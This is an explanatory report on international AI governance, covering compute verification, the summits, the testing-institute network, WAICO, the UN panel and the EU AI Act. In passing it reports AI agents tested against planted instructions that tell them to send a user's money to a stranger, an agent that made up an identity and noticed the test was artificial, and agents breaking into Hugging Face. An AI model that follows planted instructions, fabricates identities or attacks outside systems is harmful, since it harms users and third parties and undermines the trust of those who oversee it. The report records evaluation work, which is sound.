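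*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, proposes equipment that could be installed quickly in existing data centres. The design has not yet been tested in a laboratory, and the paper's introduction invites readers to look for flaws before it is. In an online discussion of the paper, a participant suggested starting with checks on how people use finished models, and inspecting the models themselves, until checks on training are ready. This would leave an important gap in a treaty that limits training. Use and training are also becoming harder to tell apart, because in much of modern training a model answers millions of questions and learns from the answers that succeed.

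The monitoring would also create a new danger for ordinary users. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would let governments read most of what people send to AI systems. The plan reserves some chips for services that keep no records, but a government could drop that protection without breaking its agreement with its rival.

The United States and China already gather intelligence on each other without permission, and they could use it to check compliance with a limit. Satellites can find large buildings with their own power plants, and spies, defectors and intercepted messages may reveal what happens inside. Intelligence works best against large sites and large staffs. It would be harder to detect 15,000 chips spread over several ordinary data centres, or a small group of researchers working on a better algorithm. A government that accuses the other of a violation may also have to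 choose between proving it and protecting its source.

If four independent methods each have a 10 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 34 percent, which is above the 20 percent threshold in the example. But the methods must fail for different reasons. If all four start from the same incomplete chip register, they may all miss a chip that isn't listed in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly combines governments' own reports, its inspections and open sources when it assesses nuclear programmes.

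These methods would still give an inspector much more evidence than a promise of human control over weapons, which a government can break by changing a setting. The Oxford report predicts that checks will be harder for AI work outside large data centres. If better algorithms allow dangerous work to be done on a few chips, agreements will become harder to verify even as inspection equipment improves.

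The modest exchange of technical practices that MacCarthy and Schonander propose is probably the most the two governments would accept today. But inspection equipment takes years to develop, so it won't be ready if work starts only after a crisis has persuaded leaders to accept limits. Governments could pay for this work now without agreeing to any limit, which is close to what the "Pacing the Frontier" letter requested.

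### The promise of 2015

The United States and China have already tried an agreement about secret activity on computers. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments or armed forces. It included no inspections or penalties, although the two sides also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime.

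The agreement at first seemed to work very well. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that the number of break-ins it attributed to Chinese groups had fallen from about 60 a month in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. If the agreement had caused this drop, that would be strong evidence that Beijing can keep a promise even without inspections.

But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably reduced hacking by officers for private profit. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with stealing companies' secrets. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and its count may also have fallen partly because the work moved from military units to more skilled groups connected to the Ministry of State Security, which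 were harder to detect.

The agreement may still have helped to keep the number low for a while. In the weeks before the visit, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions over the thefts, and Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. The threat of sanctions gave China a clear reason to restrain its hackers. The evidence fits a combination of causes better than it fits the agreement being a complete success or a complete fraud.

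By 2018 American officials said China was breaking its 2015 commitment. In March the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese intrusions into American companies' networks continued. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology companies, which officials called a violation of the commitment. Beijing denied the accusations.

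The word "intent", which Kimmel criticises, made a breach hard to prove. Investigators might show that a Chinese group had stolen the design of a jet engine, but they would also have to show that the group meant to help a company and not the air force. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP avoids this problem because any training run that exceeds it is a violation, whatever its purpose. A developer could still try to get around the limit, for instance by improving an existing model in several smaller steps, but the dispute would then be about technical records instead of motives.

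The punishment had also changed by 2018. The threat of sanctions in 2015 worked, to the extent that it did, because China could avoid them by reducing cyber theft. From July 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over a long list of complaints, of which cyber theft was only one, so doing so would no longer have been enough. An AI agreement could have the same problem. The most obvious penalty for a secret training run would be to stop selling China advanced chips, but Washington already withholds the best ones, and Beijing is trying to do without the rest.

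## The AI safety summits and the network of institutes without China

Governments have never negotiated binding limits at the international AI summits that Britain began in 2023. They meet for a few days and publish an unenforceable declaration. Each declaration still shows what Washington and Beijing were willing to sign that year. One summit also led to a lasting network of government testing bodies that includes the United States but not China.

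### Four summits

| Summit | United States | China | Main theme of the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Serious harm from frontier models |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Wider access to AI and economic growth |

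The 28 countries that signed at Bletchley agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety, as quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* But on the summit's second day, Britain left China out of a smaller meeting where governments and companies discussed testing models before release.

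Chinese officials also went to Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement, but China did not sign it. DigiChina notes that China also did not join the separate Seoul Statement, in which a smaller group of governments promised to build a network of safety institutes.

China signed the Paris summit's statement and the United States did not, a reversal of their earlier positions. China Focus counts 61 countries and blocs among the signatories. Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, while the British government complained that the text did not address national security enough. Many Chinese participants felt that the emphasis had moved from safety to development and innovation, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI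 Action Summit*.

Both powers again signed the summit declaration in New Delhi. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that three more countries joined within days. Only one of the declaration's seven pillars, as listed by MeriTalk, is about secure and trusted AI. The others include economic growth, science and training people to use the technology. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a week with plenty of investment and few binding commitments.

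Signing any of the four texts would have committed a government to little, so fear of obligations does not explain the missing signatures well. The hosts in Seoul were two American allies, Britain and South Korea. At the time of the Paris summit, Trump had been in office for three weeks and was dismantling his predecessor's AI policy. Both governments signed again in New Delhi, but that text contained far less about the dangers they had agreed on at Bletchley.

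### Ten members and a new name

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the United States became its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members agreed to work on research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and help for countries with less expertise. Their stated purpose was to understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm.

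In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* partly attributes the new focus to the need for public trust, which the government expects to speed up adoption and create jobs.

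The network finished its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. It sensibly advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn before choosing a test, check whether the model saw the questions in training, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample. But it covers only existing, automatically graded tests, and leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and tests of AI agents. Also that July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

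Under the new name, the members as a group have taken on a narrower job than the one they announced in San Francisco. Their work may still help with safety, since managing a danger depends on measuring it well. Several members also continue to test for dangerous abilities at home.

### Why China is outside

China's lack of an AI safety institute in 2024 does not fully explain its absence from the network. The founders also admitted "government mandated offices", and China has many of those. China has also had a counterpart body since February 2025 but is still not a member.

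Politics explains more about why China had not set up an AI safety institute. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that Beijing wants to lead on AI governance and would look like a follower if it copied a British and American invention. China might also have been unwelcome even if it had built an institute on the Western model. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), published in a Chinese state newspaper just before the San Francisco meeting, argued that Beijing's role in advancing the technology earned it a part in setting global norms.

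NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" among the aims in the network of CAISI, the American testing center. In this context, the phrase almost certainly covers China.

### The Chinese counterpart

China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. China Focus translates the Chinese name more closely as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is also a better description because the association leaves testing to its members. According to Asia Society, those members include a Tsinghua University institute on AI governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and two research bodies with government ties.

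The association can bring together most of the Chinese specialists a foreign institute would want to meet. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai gave foreigners a chance to engage with it. But the association can't order a developer to hand over a model, and it can't make promises for the Chinese government. Asia Society thinks the association has good relations with leading Chinese laboratories, but sees no sign of the close work between government testers and developers that CAISI has built in the United States. Asia Society would count it as a success if the US-China dialogue led Beijing to give a few of the association's members real testing powers.

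### A joint test in nine languages

In July 2025 the network published the results of its third joint test, the largest it had run by then. Neither the United States nor China took part, though some of the testing ran on code that CAISI had written. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of private information. Two AI agents each received 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The tools they used, such as a file reader, were simulations, so that no mistake could hurt anyone. There were three kinds of task:

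- a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse;
- a harmless request in which the agent comes across a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger, which it should ignore;
- a harmless request that is easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contains a password.

The larger agent, a closed model, behaved safely in 46 percent of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one did so in 23 percent. In the network's previous test, which used ordinary conversation, even the worst category scored higher than the best results in this one. The agents behaved slightly more safely in English than in the other languages overall, but the pattern did not hold for both models.

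An agent could score low without doing harm, because it also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In Farsi, the scores may instead have overstated the agents' safety. Both agents resisted planted instructions better than in English, but the Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspected that they were too clumsy in the language to carry out the attacker's orders. If so, the agents will become less safe as their Farsi improves.

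Grading was also difficult. The institutes had two other models judge each agent's behaviour and then asked people to do the same. On average the model judges disagreed with the human graders in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The model judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

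Some agents also noticed that the setting was artificial. One invented an identity for a Social Security application while describing the task as an exercise. An evaluator can't tell from this whether the agent would have done the same with a real government office.

In the second half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else the teams varied. Doubling the text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), let it solve almost no extra puzzles. Some attempts failed partly because the examiners' simulated computers were missing files. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, this problem appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. Seah and colleagues say the models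 could still have solved these puzzles another way, but admit the scores may be too low.

All this happened among friendly institutes that shared their code and instructions. An American official who hears in the bilateral dialogue that a Chinese model passed a safety test would know much less than those institutes did. The result could depend on who graded the test, in which language, and whether the files were there.

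### What absence costs

The network has no right to see unreleased models, but individual institutes get early access through voluntary agreements, such as CAISI's with American companies. No Chinese developer is known to have such an agreement with a member institute, so the institutes examine Chinese models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's.

An institute that tests an open-weight model after release can download the whole model, retrain it and try to strip out its safeguards, which an outsider usually can't do with a closed American model. But everyone else can download it on the same day. If testers need three weeks to find that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, a terrorist could have had it for three weeks, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A warning before release could have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back.

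Two of the best reasons to admit China to the network are earlier warning and a common way of measuring. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for cooperation among institutes in general because a security failure in one region could spread through AI systems worldwide. Chinese evaluators could also help with smaller questions, such as why the judge models were unusually strict in Mandarin.

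Membership alone would not produce the warning, however, because the Chinese association has no early access to models that it could share. The benefit would depend on whether companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba gave testers that access. In the near term, the network would mainly gain methods and contacts.

The main argument for keeping the group small is confidentiality. In July Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but also for "selective disclosure", which means withholding data from cyber and weapons tests and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Members may share some of that material with each other privately. If a Chinese institute joined, the Americans could stop sharing their most sensitive results, and Japan or Canada might then learn less than they do now.

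Speed is a weaker argument for excluding China, because the network was slow even without it. Ten members on good terms took about 20 months to finish a guide to the simplest kind of test. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* warned before the first meeting that collaboration has drawbacks as well as benefits, and including a rival would presumably add to the drawbacks.

Confidentiality also protects less of the network's work than it seems to. The guide is public, and much of it is about choosing among public tests, so keeping China out of the discussion that produced it protected very little. The network could have two levels, one for public methods and one for secrets. Bletchley worked roughly like this, with China present for the general discussion and absent for the one on testing. In 2024, IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*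 considered both a tiered structure and the possible inclusion of China. Beijing might refuse a lesser role, but the network could easily find out by inviting it to a joint test on a subject such as fraud.

Members have said little in public about whether they want China to join. The founding statement included a promise to engage countries "in all regions of the world", and Adam Beaumont, then interim head of the British institute, said in December 2025 that the approach to evaluation "has to be global too". Neither mentioned China. The American aim of countering authoritarian influence is the closest any member seems to have come to a position. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's safety specialists, even at summits that both attended.

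The first dispute would probably be over access to AI systems. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say they cannot properly assess a system without access to it, which in Washington can sound like a request for American technology. The two governments may find it easier to discuss testing in their own dialogue, which Bessent said he expected them to do. The network's other nine members would then know only what Washington or Beijing chose to tell them about Chinese testing.

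## The Shanghai organization and the UN bodies without the United States

The United States has opposed or ignored the two newest attempts to govern AI internationally, though it could have taken part in both. One is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026. The other pairs a United Nations panel of 40 scientists with a yearly UN dialogue among governments.

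### A treaty that promises few constraints

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, but no country had announced its membership before 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, the eve of Shanghai's annual AI conference, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, so most of the delegations did not sign that week.

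According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai and meant to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting open-source software. The Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz (2026) adds that the agreement covers AI for civilian purposes only. The agreement therefore does not cover early warning systems or automated targeting.

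The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) gives three priorities for the organisation's work:

1. training, technical cooperation and joint research, so that developing countries benefit from AI as much as others;
2. matching countries that have technology with countries that need it, and helping members spread AI through their economies;
3. supporting the UN's role in governing AI.

The list does not include testing dangerous models. CCTV also says that membership will not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development and will not stop members from working with outsiders. None of the official summaries from Beijing, Moscow or Astana mentions a power to inspect laboratories or punish a member. "Harmonising" standards normally means agreeing on common standards that each government may adopt or ignore.

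The summaries also leave out how members vote and who pays. CCTV says that members will respect one another's "sovereign equality", which would fit one vote each. But equal votes may give other members little influence if the host pays for most of the staff and courses. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015, votes depend largely on how much capital each member provides. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions.

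### Who signed and who stayed away

The table's list of the first 29 signatories comes from *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, by Supercar Blondie, a car and entertainment site, but it matches Reuters' regional counts. The later signatories are listed in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

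| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
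| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | |

By November, China counted 38 founding members. Nearly all the other countries with strong AI industries are not among them, including the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. India and the Emirates have instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips and minerals. China is the only signatory with laboratories near the frontier, although Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax (2026) that his country is one of the few with its own large language models.

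Some countries in the table also have ties to the United States, so the table is not a list of China's camp. Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes that includes the United States but not China. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil buy American chips and are among the five countries for which Washington introduced new chip licences in November. The licences were probably not a punishment for joining, since the other two countries, Singapore and Thailand, had not signed.

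### Two ratifications and no programmes yet

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to do so, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). Russia was next, and the broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. Vesti said Russia's foreign ministry would notify Beijing, which handles the treaty's paperwork as its depositary.

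The Russian accounting site Klerk (2026) first says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, then gives the same date for the Russian decree. The date more likely applies to the decree, and that would not by itself mean that WAICO legally exists.

In early November, China's state planning commission was still working to get WAICO running, according to Guangming Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("Global AI governance depends on action") (2026). So far the organisation has a treaty, a host city and a growing list of members, but no courses, standards or shared models by which to judge it.

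### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, in a resolution that passed without a vote. The Panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The resolution requires the summary to be useful for policy but "non-prescriptive", so the Panel may report that a model's safeguards often fail but may not tell governments to ban the model. The Panel, like WAICO, does not cover military AI.

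Governments discuss the findings at the Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027, and the Panel is to present an annual report at each.

According to Xinhua's account of the August session, both richer and poorer states welcomed the plan. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, said developing countries must take a full part in shaping AI governance and named sovereignty, fairness and transparency as guiding principles. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, expected the new bodies to help developing countries in particular by pooling knowledge.

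The United States once led this work at the UN, and its position changed within two years.

| General Assembly decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Wrote it | Co-sponsored it |
| Resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, July 2024 | Supported it | Wrote it |
| Creation of the Panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote taken | No vote taken |
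| Appointment of the Panel's members, February 2026 | Against | For |

The February vote was 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had picked the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Despite American opposition, they include two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Two other members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, are Chinese.

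The Panel's 40 members had about five months between their appointment and the Geneva session, which is very little time to agree on a survey of the field. Reporting only once a year is a more lasting problem, because at the British institute's latest estimated pace, the length of the cyber tasks AI models can finish grows more than fivefold between reports. The Panel also has no right to examine unreleased models, so if a company's agents escape during internal testing, the Panel will learn only what the company or an outside investigator decides to publish.

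### Why Washington says no

American officials object mainly to any international body having authority over AI. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He placed his trust in the independence and sovereignty of nations. Before the February vote, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

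Trump took the same position in Shenzhen in November 2026, when he spoke against "globalist regulation". If his objection is to who writes the rules, it is compatible with the moderate safety rules he said he and Xi wanted, because a deal between the two presidents lets them write the rules themselves.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complains more specifically that too many international efforts promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

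That last complaint has a basis. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and other Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy. But the Action Plan proposed using America's position in international bodies to push back, and voting against 40 scientists with one ally does not do that.

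Lovelace's objection doesn't fit the Panel well, because a body that may only write non-prescriptive summaries cannot dictate anything. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what comes later, since a shared scientific assessment can become the basis for a treaty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also only reviews research, published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, the convention and dozens of other organisations.

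### Why China builds institutions

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi as calling WAICO a major move to "answer the call of the Global South", the usual term for the world's poorer countries. Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, says that these countries are badly underrepresented in AI rule-making and that WAICO gives them a permanent way to take part. It contrasts WAICO with unnamed states that build "digital high walls" and exclusive technology clubs.

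The newspaper presents the organisation as the latest step in a steady effort by China. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored its UN resolution on AI skills. In 2025 it issued *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes AI as an "international public good", and proposed WAICO the same day. CGTN (2026) reported in June that the government was speeding up work on WAICO.

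The complaint about representation is fair, because the Bletchley meeting of governments and companies on testing was for a small group and the testing network has ten members. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

China also gains in ways that its officials mention less. Many of its leading models are open-weight, so an organisation that promotes open software and matches suppliers with buyers will help Chinese companies find users. If engineers in Laos or Senegal train on Chinese models and adopt standards that fit those models, switching to an American supplier later will cost more. These gains don't make the offer to poorer countries false, since a Chinese model can be useful to both a hospital and Chinese industry.

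China describes the UN as the main channel for AI governance, but it may have wanted a second one where it has more influence. At the UN, it is one of 193 members, and the Europeans and their allies have plenty of influence over texts. China proposed and hosts the Shanghai organization, and is by far the strongest technological power in it.

### What the other members want

Kazakhstan told its public that it was joining to gain access to good practice, strengthen its AI skills and narrow the technology gap, according to Zakon.kz. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. On the evening of the signing, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that the organisation would help countries benefit equally and avoid an "intelligence divide", as 吳 reports in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*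 ("China founds WAICO with 29 countries").

Russia wants customers as well as partners, and Grigorenko said that membership would help promote Russian products in foreign markets. He also said that Moscow favours transparent rules for "extraterritorial technologies", by which he presumably meant foreign services that operate in Russia from abroad.

Governments that join for training, models and computing power will probably get the first two more easily than the third. Training people is cheap, and China has plenty of engineers who can teach. Its open-weight models are already free to download. Computing power is much harder to provide because China itself is short of advanced chips.

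UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI. At $30,000 a chip, the whole fund would buy 100,000 chips, leaving nothing for buildings or electricity. The US government approved almost nine times as many chips for China alone in the six months to May 2026. A fund of that size could give universities and ministries some computing power, but it would not pay for a frontier AI laboratory in a country such as Zambia.

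### What they can do without Washington

In a hypothetical case, the health ministry of Zambia, one of WAICO's founders, wants an AI model to help nurses in rural clinics decide which patients need a doctor first. WAICO could train the ministry's engineers and supply an open-weight Chinese model that runs on a few ordinary chips. The engineers could learn from the UN Panel's report that models often perform worse in languages with little training data. This help would leave the ministry better off and would not require US agreement.

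The ministry would still need to know whether this model gives safe advice in Bemba. WAICO could make its largest contribution to safety by testing models in its members' languages. These include dozens that the big laboratories rarely test, and the members will be heavy users of models whose safeguards have looked weak in American tests. Kenya, a member of the testing network, could bring the methods of its nine-language exercise to WAICO.

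The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a more ambitious model. It helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that they do not divert it to weapons. Access to the technology gives states a reason to accept the inspections. WAICO could similarly offer models and computing power only to governments that test the models and report accidents. At present its sponsors offer the technology and promise not to attach such conditions.

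The agency also had both superpowers as members from the start. WAICO has only China, so it could not inspect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind even if its treaty allowed inspections. The United States is a member of the UN, but the UN has not given the Panel or the Dialogue the power to inspect companies, and the American government would almost certainly refuse to cooperate if the UN tried.

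The absence of the United States is less of an obstacle to testing Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are based in China, a founding member of WAICO. China could invite the organization to test their models before release without any concession from the United States, but it has not announced any plan to do so.

### Is Washington handing the rules to China?

Critics of American policy often argue that if the United States stays away, China will write the rules. The facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union show how this can happen. A Chinese company drafts a technical text, few others attend to contest it, and a ministry with a small staff adopts it because it is ready to use. WAICO could produce AI standards in the same way, with less opposition.

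So far, though, it has produced no standards. Many of the technical standards that companies follow come from elsewhere, such as the joint AI committee of two older standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The American National Standards Institute runs that committee's secretariat, and American engineers still take part alongside Chinese experts despite the US retreat from UN bodies.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a useful precedent. The Obama administration lobbied allies not to join, but Britain joined in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank adopted environmental and social rules close to the World Bank's and financed many of its early projects jointly with established lenders. Even without the United States, China could not run the bank however it liked, because wealthy members cared about its standards and the bank needed their reputation to borrow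 cheaply.

WAICO has no such members. If the precedent is a guide, China will have more control over the Shanghai organisation than over the bank, but the organisation will matter less to companies that sell mainly in America, Europe and Japan. America's absence probably gives China an advantage in the countries that signed, especially in shaping what their officials learn and which models they use, but it does not give China the power to set rules for the world's leading developers.

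The claim looks even weaker at the UN. The European Union backed the new bodies, the Panel includes as many Americans as Chinese, and 117 countries voted for its members. The United States has mainly given up its own chance to shape the text, which its allies can still influence.

### Can bodies without enforcement change much?

Sceptics make the simpler objection that institutions without enforcement powers change little, whoever leads them. Neither WAICO's record so far nor China's 2024 resolution refutes this. The resolution had 140 co-sponsors partly because it committed them to little.

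Other cases are more encouraging. The unenforceable Bletchley declaration helped lead to the network of testing institutes, and expert dialogues preceded the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. In both cases, governments later acted on an idea that a weaker forum had spread.

The IPCC's record is also some of the sceptics' best evidence. Its reports made it much harder for governments to deny the science and informed every major climate agreement, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the first report. An authoritative assessment can help governments recognize that they share a problem, but it cannot make them pay to solve it.

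The value of an AI assessment depends on what its readers would otherwise believe. Officials in Washington and London have their own testers and intelligence agencies, so they will learn little from an annual survey of published research. A minister in Togo may otherwise have to rely on sources that sell AI. If the Panel reports that a popular model readily helps with fraud, the minister's government can choose another one. If enough governments did so, the developer would lose customers even without international enforcement.

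WAICO could have a similar effect if it published test results for the models it recommends. The Chinese developers would have a reason to improve, because WAICO would control part of their access to new markets. If it gave a Chinese model a failing grade, that would be strong evidence that it can do more than promote Chinese products.

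## European rules that reach American and Chinese developers

The European Union has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and it can set conditions for selling to them without American or Chinese approval. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. As the lawyer Elisabetta Righini puts it in The Next Web, "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach." Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

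The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". If making two versions of a product costs more than making one, a company will follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. For AI, the strength of this effect depends on the rule. A developer tests a model for biological risks once, and any fix benefits users in Texas as much as users in Spain, but the developer can easily label AI-generated pictures only in Spain.

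### What the Act requires of the largest models

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes a model has this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, doing standard 16-bit training at half their top speed, would reach that threshold in about 23 days. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users.

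The provider of such a model has four further duties:

- to test the model, including organised attempts to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights;
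- to record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- to protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, against theft and intrusion.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these into specific procedures. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI established on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July.

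The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office can demand documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

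The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion. Righini notes that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation.

### Who signed the Code

Signing the code is one way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. According to Christoph, it can also expect more questions. The table uses the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026.

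| | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
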